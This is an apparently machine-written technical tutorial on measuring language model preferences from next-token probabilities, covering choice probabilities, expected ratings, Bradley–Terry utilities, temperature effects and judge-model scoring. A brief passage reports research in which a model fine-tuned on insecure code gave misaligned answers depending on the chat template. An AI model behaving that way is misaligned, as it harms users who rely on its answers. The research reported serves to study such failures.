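# Measuring language model preferences from next-token probabilities, and the effect of probability-mass thresholds

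## What it means to read a preference from a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write a reply by running such a model repeatedly, each time picking one piece and adding it to the text, until the reply is complete. Someone who wants to know what a model tends to favour, say one task over another or a 4 over a 2 on a survey scale, can have it write many replies and count how often each answer appears. A quicker method is to take the preference directly from the probabilities the model computes for the first piece of its reply, without having it write anything.

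Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have used next-token probabilities to measure a model's attitudes to risk, its political opinions, the motives it attributes to a whistleblower and the tasks it chooses. The method takes little compute, and it always returns a number, even when the model was about to write something other than the answers being compared.

### From text to probabilities

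Models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries in recent models. The letter A is normally a single token, but a number may need two. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a number between 1 and 30, and it wrote 17 as a 1 followed by a 7. They changed the answer to 15 by altering one value inside the network. Both answers begin with the token 1, so looking only at the first token would have missed the change.

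For a given text x, the model computes one raw score for every token i in its vocabulary V. This score is the logit, u. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, as Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j \in V} \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The result is the next-token distribution, and τ is the temperature. When τ is 1, the logits are unchanged. Lower values shift probability towards the top-scoring token, and very high values spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary.

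Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 5 for "A", 4 for "B" and 9 for "Sure". At temperature 1, softmax gives "A" a probability of 0.018, "B" 0.007 and "Sure" 0.976. "A" is about 2.7 times as likely as "B", because the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}\right)$$

If the logit of "Sure" drops from 9 to 0, the probability of "A" rises to 0.73 and that of "B" to 0.27, but the odds between them are still 2.7.

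A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text. The chat template is the fixed set of marker tokens and role names placed around the messages to separate the user's part from the assistant's. Changing the template can change results a good deal. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues tested a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. It gave misaligned answers about 58% of the time when the template called the two parties User and Assistant, and under 6% when it called them User_1 and User_2.

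The kind of model behind the template also matters. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and reply as an assistant. Reading probabilities made sense for base models because, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, models such as the original GPT-3 followed instructions so badly that their free text was hard to interpret. Ranking the permitted options by probability avoided this problem. Instruction-tuned models write usable replies, but the way those replies open is often very predictable. On school-level maths problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995, while the base version spreads its probability much more widely.

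Tuning also changes the content of the answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random integer, and in every pair the tuned model was further from an even spread. For gemma-3-4b and the range 1 to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even was 0.135 in the base model and 0.966 in the tuned one. So a preference measured in a tuned model may well be a product of the tuning, and a result from a base model does not carry over to its tuned version.

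### Two prompts and where to read them

The scored position is the point in the text at which the researcher reads the next-token distribution. In a forced choice between two options it falls here:

```
Below are two tasks. Pick the one you would rather do.
A: Write a short poem about a harbour.
B: Sort forty invoices by date.
Reply with A or B only.
Answer:  <-- scored position
```

The answer set, meaning the answers that the researcher counts, consists of A and B. The quantity of interest is the choice probability, the probability of one letter against the other. A rating question has the same shape, with the digits 1 to 5 as its answer set:

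```
How much would you like to do this task?
Task: Sort forty invoices by date.
Reply with one digit from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).
Answer:  <-- scored position
```

Here the usual summary is the expected rating, an average of the scale points weighted by their probabilities.

Published prompts vary around this pattern. Buchanan and Foster end theirs with an unfinished sentence, "I choose Option", and a blank. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, ask for a whole number from 1 to 10 for the safety of a night-time walk. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, use a six-point scale and end with the word "Answer:". For the base version of their model, they dropped the instruction to give a single number and added four worked ratings from an unrelated survey, to make a digit the likely continuation. This adjustment is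 sensible, but it means that the two versions of the model are not given quite the same question.

### What "preference" means here

Huang and Liu use the word "preference" for the way a model distributes its probability, in a given context, among answers that are all valid. The measurement supports little more than the claim that a model regularly tends to favour one answer over another, and it does not require the model to want or feel anything. Similarly, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) refer to the opinions of language models for brevity in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, but note in a footnote that they do not take the models to have opinions of their own. Nguyen and Lin also use "knowledge" and "recognition" as names for measured properties of a model's output.

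Language models' preferences are fairly regular. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, with no right answer. The models chose the larger number 70 to 79% of the time, depending on the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one ranking of outcomes to each model's pairwise choices in each of four domains, and the rankings predicted choices left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. As its title indicates, however, the paper concludes that preferences that predict forced choices can fail to act as incentives.

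Buchanan and Foster make the strongest claim for the method, which is that an open model's logits let us observe its utilities directly. Economists have long modelled human choice as a fixed utility for each option plus random noise, and for one standard kind of noise the choice probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Economists have to estimate people's utilities from their choices, whereas an open model's logits can simply be read. But the equivalence holds for any softmax, whatever its logits encode, so it does not by itself show that the model has a stable utility. Buchanan and Foster accept this and test for stability separately, with menus of investments that differ in return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost always respected dominance, meaning that they passed over an investment that was worse on both counts. However, moving an option to another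 place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. The order of preference was fairly stable but its strength was not, which is a difficulty for the method because choice probabilities measure strength.

Blumer and colleagues found that sampled choices are similarly sensitive to how a question is presented. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever baby name came first in 82% of comparisons, and seemingly immaterial rewordings of the question strengthened or weakened some of the tendencies.

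Ratings that a model gives of its own state call for even more caution. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9, and compared the expected digit with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. Where rating and probe were positively and significantly related, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when read before the question, and 13.6% when read after it. The question itself displaced the state it was meant to measure, so a happiness rating of 7 describes the model's next-token prediction and is only weak evidence of its state before the question.

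### Whose answer the number describes

The same calculation can answer quite different questions, and only the prompt shows which one a researcher is asking. *Social Priors* (2026) gives a model two tasks, tells it to choose one and carry it out, and measures the choice from the probabilities of the two letters. It presents every pair in both orders. The result is the model's own preference, or as close to it as this method gets. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) calls such choices revealed rather than stated, because the model has to complete the task it chooses.

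Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* that a preference a model displays may belong to the persona it has adopted rather than to the model itself. The helpful assistant is only the default persona. When they prompted an "evil" persona, its task preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's.

Having a model simulate a person is different from reading the model's own preferences. Wu and Shi gave their model an age, a gender and a student status and had it rate a whistleblower's motives as that respondent would. Santurkar and colleagues first recorded a model's default answers to opinion polls, then told it in separate runs to answer as, for instance, a Democrat. A simulated answer is a prediction about people, so it can be wrong, and researchers can check it against real respondents.

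In model-based judging, a model assesses a text, either by grading one answer or by picking the better of two. Martorell and Bianchi took their expected digit from this line of work. Judging can also use other methods, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) has the model write out, as a decimal number, the probability that one response beats another. Related work applies the token calculation to subjects other than texts. Nguyen and Lin use it to rate the safety of a place, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses it to rate a patient's symptoms.

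A probability of 0.8 for A could be the model's own preference, a simulation of people's preferences, or a judgement of quality, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. There is no correct value for the model's own preference, but a simulation should match the people simulated, and a judgement of quality should match competent graders.

### Reading probabilities against sampling replies

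Suppose a model's true probability of answering A is 0.5 and a researcher samples 100 replies. The standard error of the observed share of A answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so the share will fall outside the range 0.40 to 0.60 in about one such experiment in twenty. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 replies. Reading the probability directly takes a single run of the model and has no sampling error.

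Ansari checked that the two methods agree in cases where they should. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the calculated probability of a valid number was 0.1504, and the share of valid numbers in 5,000 sampled replies was 0.1442. The standard error of that share is about 0.005, so sampling error could explain the difference.

Reading the probabilities removes only the noise that comes from sampling replies, so its benefit depends on how much of the noise that is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the example of a test where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one sampled reply per question, the variance is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and 1/12 from differences between questions. Reading the probabilities removes the 1/6, which cuts the variance by two thirds. Only asking more questions reduces the error from the remaining 1/12.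 Lowering the temperature is no substitute for reading the probabilities, because it changes the model's behaviour and may only move the variance elsewhere. At temperature zero, a model that gives A a probability of 0.51 and B a probability of 0.49 will answer A every time, which is why Huang and Liu warn that a repeated answer does not show concentrated probability.

A direct reading can still contain errors. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines with different number formats, the most likely integer agreed in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. A reading is also exact only for one wording of one prompt, and doesn't show what the result would be for another wording.

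The larger drawback of a direct reading is that it covers only one position, whereas a sample covers the whole reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice survey questions and compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer in the model's written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat the two differed in up to 66% of cases. Many of its replies opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", or declined to answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version the figure was as low as 13%, and these models are now old. More recent comparisons look better, at least where the prompt asks for a bare number. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 between written and expected ratings, and only 6 of the 32,000 replies that Martorell and Bianchi sampled contained no digit.

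Sometimes the token probabilities at the first position of a response don't give a usable measure of preference. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) has two versions of its forced-choice prompts, one that asks for only a letter and one that invites the model to reason first. In the reasoning version, the letter comes after text the model has not yet written at the first position. Logits are also unavailable for many proprietary models. Buchanan and Foster used repeated samples for those models. Wu and Shi read probabilities from an open model but took a single sampled digit per prompt from four Claude models.

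The calculation can also differ greatly from behaviour when a model reasons before it answers. Under its default chat template, Qwen3-0.6B puts a probability of 0.99965 on the marker that opens a block of reasoning, and Ansari found that the total probability of all the valid integers fell to around 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even these tiny probabilities can be rescaled to sum to one and read as preferences. In the toy vocabulary, rescaling likewise gives "A" 0.73 and "B" 0.27, whether the two letters hold nearly all the probability or "Sure" holds 98% of it. It is unclear what these numbers mean when the model was unlikely to give any permitted answer.

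## Computing choice probabilities and expected ratings

The usual measures of a model's preference depend only on the ratios between the probabilities of the permitted answers, so the total probability on those answers cancels out.

### Choice probabilities and log-odds

Let p(A) and p(B) be the probabilities of two letters at the scored position, so that the answer mass is M = p(A) + p(B). The choice probability of A is

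$$q(A) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{M}$$

Dividing by M is called renormalising, and the result is a conditional probability: how likely A is, given that the model answers A or B at all. Ansari interprets the renormalised probabilities of integers in the same way. Substituting the softmax formula for p(A) and p(B) gives

$$q(A) = \frac{\exp(u_A/\tau)}{\exp(u_A/\tau)+\exp(u_B/\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(u_A-u_B)/\tau\right)}$$

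The sum over the whole vocabulary has cancelled and, as with the odds, only the gap between the two logits is left.

The log-odds express the same preference on a scale without limits:

$$\ell(A,B) = \log p(A) - \log p(B) = \frac{u_A-u_B}{\tau}$$

Computing the log-odds, log p(A) − log p(B), doesn't require renormalising. If M is p(A) + p(B), and q(A) and q(B) are the renormalised probabilities, then p(A) = M × q(A) and p(B) = M × q(B), so log M appears in both terms and cancels. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of choosing A of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

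Averaging over several wordings of a question can give different results on the probability and log-odds scales. Suppose A has a choice probability of 0.50 under one wording and 0.999 under another. The average of the probabilities is 0.75. The average of the log-odds is 3.45, which converts back to a probability of 0.97. The second result is higher because the near-certain reading has a very large log-odds. Neither average is wrong, but they can support quite different descriptions of how strong a preference is.

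### Expected ratings

For a rating scale, the expected rating R weights each scale point k by its renormalised probability:

$$R = \sum_k k\,q(k) = \frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{M}, \qquad M = \sum_k p(k)$$

Its variance measures how widely the probability spreads around R:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_k (k-R)^2\,q(k) = \frac{\sum_k (k-R)^2\,p(k)}{M}$$

For example, a model might give the digits 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 at the scored position. These probabilities add up to an answer mass of 0.40, and the other 0.60 is on tokens that are not ratings.

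| Rating k | p(k) | q(k) = p(k)/0.40 | k × q(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Total | 0.40 | 1.000 | 3.575 |

The expected rating R is 3.575. The variance is 0.944, so the standard deviation is 0.97. The most likely answer is 4, and R is lower because the digits below 4 together have three times the probability of 5.

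If all five probabilities were ten times smaller, M would be 0.04. The numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor, so R would still be 3.575 with a standard deviation of 0.97. Neither number reflects the missing probability, although the rating could have been noticeably different if the model had put that probability on digits.

The names for these quantities vary across papers. Wu and Shi call M the digit mass and R the expressed rating. Ansari calls M valid mass, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* calls it option mass.

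Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced the weighted score to model-based judging in *G-Eval*, a Microsoft method for grading generated text with GPT-4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three steps. The judge model first writes a detailed rubric, for instance for the coherence of a summary. It then grades the text, and the score is the average of the values 1 to 5 weighted by their token probabilities, with a formula that explicitly divides by the sum of those probabilities. The last step divides this average by the maximum score, so that it falls between 0 and 1.

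A later formula, in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), omits that division. GPT-4o grades replies from 0 to 100 for how well they respect human values, and the score is the sum of each number times its probability. In the paper's example, the judge gives "30" a 60% probability and "40" a 40% probability, so the score is 34. These probabilities add up to one, so dividing by M would change nothing. But if the judge gave 30% to "30", 20% to "40" and the remaining 50% to words, the formula as printed would return 17. The reply would look more harmful only because the judge was less likely to answer with a number. In the 1-to-5 example, the undivided sum is 1.43, which is easy to mistake for a genuine low rating because it is still on the scale.

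Researchers without access to token probabilities can estimate R by sampling. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran its G-Eval judge 20 times at temperature 1 and averaged the scores. With the standard deviation of 0.97 from the example above, 20 valid ratings would give a standard error of 0.97/√20, or about 0.22 scale points.

### From pairs of options to a utility scale

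To place many options on one scale, researchers often fit the Bradley–Terry model to pairwise choices. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on it, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recounts. Each option i has a positive strength λ, and the probability that it beats option j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

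This has the same form as the choice probability. Taking the logarithm of each strength as the option's utility, θ = log λ, turns the log-odds into a difference of two utilities:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so the utilities have no natural zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes them as identified only up to an additive constant. Researchers usually set either one option's utility or the average utility to zero.

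The Bradley–Terry model fits any choice probability for a single pair perfectly, so the fit is no evidence of a utility. With three options the fit can fail, because the log-odds have to add up. Suppose a language model prefers writing a poem to sorting invoices with log-odds of 1, and sorting invoices to proofreading a contract with log-odds of 2. Bradley–Terry then predicts that it prefers the poem to the contract with log-odds of 3, a choice probability of 0.95. With 20 options, 19 free utilities have to fit 190 pairs, which is a much stricter test.

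Real readings rarely add up exactly, so the fitted scale only approximates them. When the data are choices, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which uses the model to place texts on a scale, notes that this method treats all comparisons as independent. When the data are log-odds read directly from the language model, least squares is simpler. If every pair has a reading, an option's utility is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options.

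Suppose the measured probability of choosing the poem over the contract is 0.80 instead of the predicted 0.95. Least squares then gives utilities of 0.80 for the poem, 0.33 for the invoices and −1.13 for the contract. These imply probabilities of 0.61 for poem over invoices, 0.81 for invoices over contract and 0.87 for poem over contract, compared with measured values of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.80. The utilities rank the tasks correctly but give the wrong strength for all three preferences.

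One remedy is a richer model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. It also allows for difficult choices that come down to a coin flip, which happens with probability α:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}$$

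With α at 0.2, a utility gap of 3 produces a choice probability of 0.86 instead of 0.95, and no gap can raise the probability above 0.90. Fitting the plain model to such data would make strong preferences look weaker than they are.

The answer mass M cancels from each pair's log-odds before the fit begins, so a pair with an answer mass of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.99 unless the researcher weights or filters the pairs.

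### What an average assumes and what it hides

Averaging scale points treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The next-token distribution doesn't guarantee this, since the model chooses between digits whose labels might be "slightly agree" and "strongly agree". If the step from 4 to 5 counted double, the 5 would be worth 6 and the rating in the running example would rise from 3.575 to 3.70.

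Unequal steps can also give different expected ratings to models that would tie if the steps were equal. With equal steps, a model certain of 4 and a model split evenly between 3 and 5 both have an expected rating of 4. With the longer top step, the split model scores 4.5. The most likely answer and the median avoid this problem because they don't use distances between scale points, although the most likely answer ignores every digit but the most probable one.

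The expected rating can be one that the model would almost never give. A model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has an expected rating of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A model that is certain of 3 has the same expected rating but a standard deviation of 0. Ratings of a divisive political statement could plausibly be split like the first model's, so an expected rating near the middle of the scale is hard to interpret without its standard deviation or, better, all five probabilities.

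### The effect of temperature

Changing the temperature τ scales every log-odds by the same factor. For example, a log-odds of 1 at temperature 1 becomes 2 at temperature 0.5 and 0.5 at temperature 2, so the choice probability changes from 0.73 to 0.88 and 0.62, respectively. Bradley–Terry utilities fitted to the log-odds by least squares scale by the same factor, so the order of the options stays the same.

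For ratings, a researcher who has the renormalised probabilities at temperature 1 can calculate them for any other temperature:

$$q_\tau(k) = \frac{q(k)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

Applied to the running example, this gives:

| Temperature | q(1) | q(2) | q(3) | q(4) | q(5) | R | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.186 | 0.743 | 0.046 | 3.80 | 0.57 |
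| 1 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.133 | 0.243 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 3.34 | 1.22 |

At temperatures near zero, R approaches the most likely answer, 4. At very high temperatures it approaches 3, the middle of the scale, whatever the model's preference.

Unlike Bradley–Terry utilities, expected ratings can rank tasks differently at different temperatures. Suppose one task has a probability of 0.45 on a rating of 1 and 0.55 on a rating of 5, and another has all its probability on 4. At temperature 1, the first task's expected rating is 3.2, which is lower than the second's. At temperature 0.1, it is 4.5, which is higher.

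Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, applied these formulas to a psychological questionnaire about moral judgements. Models answered 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 5 while playing each of 100 personas. Sampling each combination of question and persona ten times took 30,000 requests per model, whereas reading the probabilities takes one request per combination, or 3,000. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues used the probabilities to calculate how the results would vary with temperature. They then checked the smallest models by sampling 50 replies per combination at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the samples agreed well with the calculated curves.

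Costa and colleagues measure robustness as one divided by the average standard deviation of a model's ratings. This measure falls quickly as temperature rises and goes to infinity as temperature approaches zero, so a robustness figure means little without the temperature used. They compare models at a temperature of 0.1.

Answer mass also depends on temperature. In the toy vocabulary with logits of 5 for "A", 4 for "B" and 9 for "Sure", M is 0.024 at temperature 1 and 0.18 at temperature 2. Temperature 1 is the natural choice for measuring M because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Converting M to another temperature requires the logits of the whole vocabulary, while converting R requires only the answers' logits.

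### The average against the most likely answer

A model's own preferences have no correct value, so it is hard to test which summary works better for them. The best evidence comes from tasks where the model acts as a judge, because researchers can compare its scores with human verdicts.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean judgement with the most likely one, using four judge models from 2023 and 2024. The test data were pairs of responses in which one was known to be better: 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The models rated the two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 9, rated them together, or named the better one. Picking the better response earned one point, and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate than the most likely judgement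 in 92 of 120 comparisons, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same models and data. With separate ratings and no written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o, and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Almost all of that gain comes from breaking ties. The most likely digit was the same for both responses in 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. In those ties, the mean was higher for the right response 72% and 69% of the time. Since a tie already counts as half a point, breaking them adds about 0.17 × 22 = 3.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 for Llama, out of total gains of 4.0 and 7.1. Where the top digits differed, Wang and colleagues found the two methods similarly accurate. So the mean is better at detecting slight preferences, but this does not show that 3.575 is closer than 4 to some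 true rating.

Using the most likely digit as the rating still produced ties in 20% of GPT-4o's comparisons, even on a scale from 1 to 99. Using the mean instead, rounded to a whole number, reduced this to 3%.

Using the mean helps less after a judge has written out its reasoning, because the judge then tends to put most of its probability on one score. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses separately, the standard deviation of its score distribution, with scores rescaled to 0–1, averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Averaged over the four judges, dropping the reasoning improved the accuracy of separate ratings on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 for the most likely digit. Dropping the reasoning does not help in every format. When Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, had to name the better response in MT-Bench, the accuracy of its mean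 judgement fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the probability extends below it. This lowers the rating to 1.59 for the model split between 1 and 5, and leaves it at 3 for the model certain of 3. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama, so the information lost in the plain mean made little difference there.

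*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with ties in more recent judges. It compared the judges' written ratings of 5,000 pairs of responses with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of cases and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied in over 40%. Written ratings were also unstable. When each judge rated the same response ten times at temperature 0.7, even the most consistent models gave their most common rating just 70 to 80% of the time.

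Probability-weighted ratings have no sampling noise and rarely tie. The table gives average accuracy over ten collections of paired responses, with ties between written ratings broken at random. It also gives the rank correlation with GPT-5 mini's ordering of responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts.

| Judge | Accuracy, written 1–10 rating | Accuracy, weighted rating | Rank correlation, written | Rank correlation, weighted |
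|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.25 | no result |

The weighted rating was better throughout for three judges and much worse for the other two. Girrbach and colleagues explain that Prometheus did not follow the prompt. Its accuracy of 0.00 probably reflects missing or identical scores rather than bad judgement, since random guessing would be right about half the time. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to poorly calibrated logits. Their formula as printed also omits the division by M, so a low answer mass would distort the scores too. When Qwen3 was asked whether a response was good, the probability it gave to "yes" reached an accuracy of 0.78. It could evidently tell good responses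 from bad, but the probabilities of the digits at the scored position reflected this poorly.

Even for the three successful judges, the weighted method matched absolute ratings from people and GPT-4 hardly any better than the judges' written ratings did. Its average correlation was 0.64 for Selene-1, 0.60 for Llama and 0.59 for Phi-4, compared with 0.63, 0.61 and 0.59 for written ratings from 1 to 10. This fits the explanation that weighting helps by separating close cases.

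The largest test is by Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*. They had GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles, from title and abstract alone, on the four-point scale of the UK's national research assessment. The assessment panels' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average score for each article's department. That average is a rough measure of an article's quality, but it is equally rough for every method. Each request returned the five most likely tokens, and they renormalised the probabilities of those that were scores. In their worked example, 4 has a probability of 0.3 and 3 and 2 have 0.1 each, which gives a weighted score of 3.4.

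Weighted scores had the highest correlation with the departmental averages in 24 of 34 fields, which contain 98% of the articles, but in only 3 of the 10 arts and humanities fields. The improvement over the established method, which lets the model discuss the article before scoring it, was small. The new prompt asks for the score alone. Taking the most likely score from this prompt did worse than the established method, so the gain came from using the probabilities rather than from the prompt.

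The model usually put nearly all the probability on one score. In one typical reply, 3 had a probability of 0.997, and the weighted score was 2.997. Thelwall and Yang used rank correlations, so even tiny differences between articles could help rank them. But some differences this small are noise, because a commercial interface does not always return the same distribution for the same prompt. When they sent one request five times, the probability of a 4 varied between 0.08 and 0.18, and it differed even between identical replies.

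Thelwall and Yang also asked the model to state a percentage for each of the four scores. For health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same percentages (10%, 20%, 40% and 30%) whatever the article. Thelwall and Yang then took the score with the highest percentage in each reply as the model's answer. In other replies about the same articles, that answer was 3 over 90% of the time, although those percentages implied a 40% chance of a 3. The token probabilities were much closer than the stated percentages to the scores in repeated replies.

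There is less evidence for ratings of a model's own state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the expected digit, the most likely digit and a sampled digit on the same 32,000 answers. The expected digit correlated more strongly than the other two with the state their probes detected, which favours it if the probes measure what they should.

### When probabilities and choices move in opposite directions

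After changing a prompt, an experimenter can record how much an option's probability changes or whether the model's choice changes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, recorded both and found that they can give opposite results.

Rastogi had six open models choose between candidates, such as films, based on short profiles, then name a rival they had rejected and what its profile lacked. He added a sentence with the missing fact to the rival's profile and asked again. As controls, he used an irrelevant sentence of similar length and also added both sentences to a third candidate's profile. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When this fact was added, the model switched to that film in its written answer, but the probability of the film's letter in a forced one-token answer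 rose only from 0.055 to 0.079. The irrelevant sentence raised the probability more, to 0.089, without changing the written choice.

The experiment had three versions, which differed in the models or the number of candidates. Across them, the two measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons between relevant and irrelevant sentences, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons of where the sentence was placed. The disagreement was clearest for the irrelevant sentence in the version with six candidates. In 36 items, the model switched to the edited candidate only when the sentence was in the rejected rival's profile, and in 9 only when it was in the third candidate's. Yet on average the sentence raised the rival's probability by 0.026 less than it raised the third candidate's, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.046.

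A simple mechanism could produce such a result, but it does not fit Rastogi's data. If two options rise from 0.49 to 0.51 and a third falls from 0.40 to 0.10, two choices change in the options' favour while the average probability drops by 0.087. Most items would then show a rise, but 226 moved down and 181 up. Rastogi also tested whether the rival had less room to rise because it started higher, and adjusting for this widened the gap to 0.082. He then replaced the probability with the lead over the strongest competitor, which should track changes of choice more closely, and the result still agreed with the probabilities rather than the choices.

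The disagreement remains unexplained, but the two measures covered slightly different data. The choice came from a written answer and the probability from a forced single token. In the six-candidate version, Rastogi had about 550 usable pairs for choices and just over 400 for probabilities, mainly because all the candidate letters appeared in one model's output in only 32.8% of cases. Some of the other results also depended on different models. Mistral drove one change in choices, while Llama drove the matching change in probabilities. A shift in choice probability is therefore weak evidence that the model would choose differently, unless the written answers also shift.

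## Deciding which tokens count as an answer

The answer mass M is the total probability of the tokens that the experimenter counts as answers. A reader would take "4", "4" with a space in front and "four" as the same rating, but they are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. If the experimenter leaves out one of these spellings, its probability goes into the remainder, as if the model had not answered.

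### Several spellings of one answer

Most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, have one token for "4" and another for "4" preceded by a space. The end of the prompt largely determines which is more likely. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and no space, the spaced token is a natural continuation. At the start of a new chat turn, no space is needed, so the token without one is more likely.

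Suppose a model answering a 1-to-5 question gives these probabilities at the scored position, with almost nothing on 1 and 2 and the remaining 0.10 on unrelated words:

| Rating | Bare digit | Digit with leading space | Number word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The answer mass and the expected rating R then depend on the list:

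| Tokens counted | M | R |
|---|---|---|
| Bare digits | 0.10 | 3.60 |
| Bare and spaced digits | 0.80 | 3.85 |
| Digits and number words | 0.90 | 3.92 |

Counting only bare digits would suggest that this model rarely answers the question, when it answers nine times out of ten. The rating would also be inaccurate, because the probability on bare digits is skewed towards 3. Ansari warns that scoring a single spelling gives a plausible but wrong answer, with nothing in the output to reveal the error. He adds up the probabilities of the bare and spaced forms of every number.

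Adding more strings to the list can lead to counting tokens that don't begin an answer. "Four" might be a rating or the start of "Four things matter here", and "A" might be a choice of option A or the start of "A difficult choice". Some real answers also don't begin with an answer token. If a model puts its rating in quotation marks or bold type, the first token is a quotation mark or an asterisk, and the rating that follows adds nothing to M. It helps to print the most likely tokens for a few dozen prompts before settling on a list.

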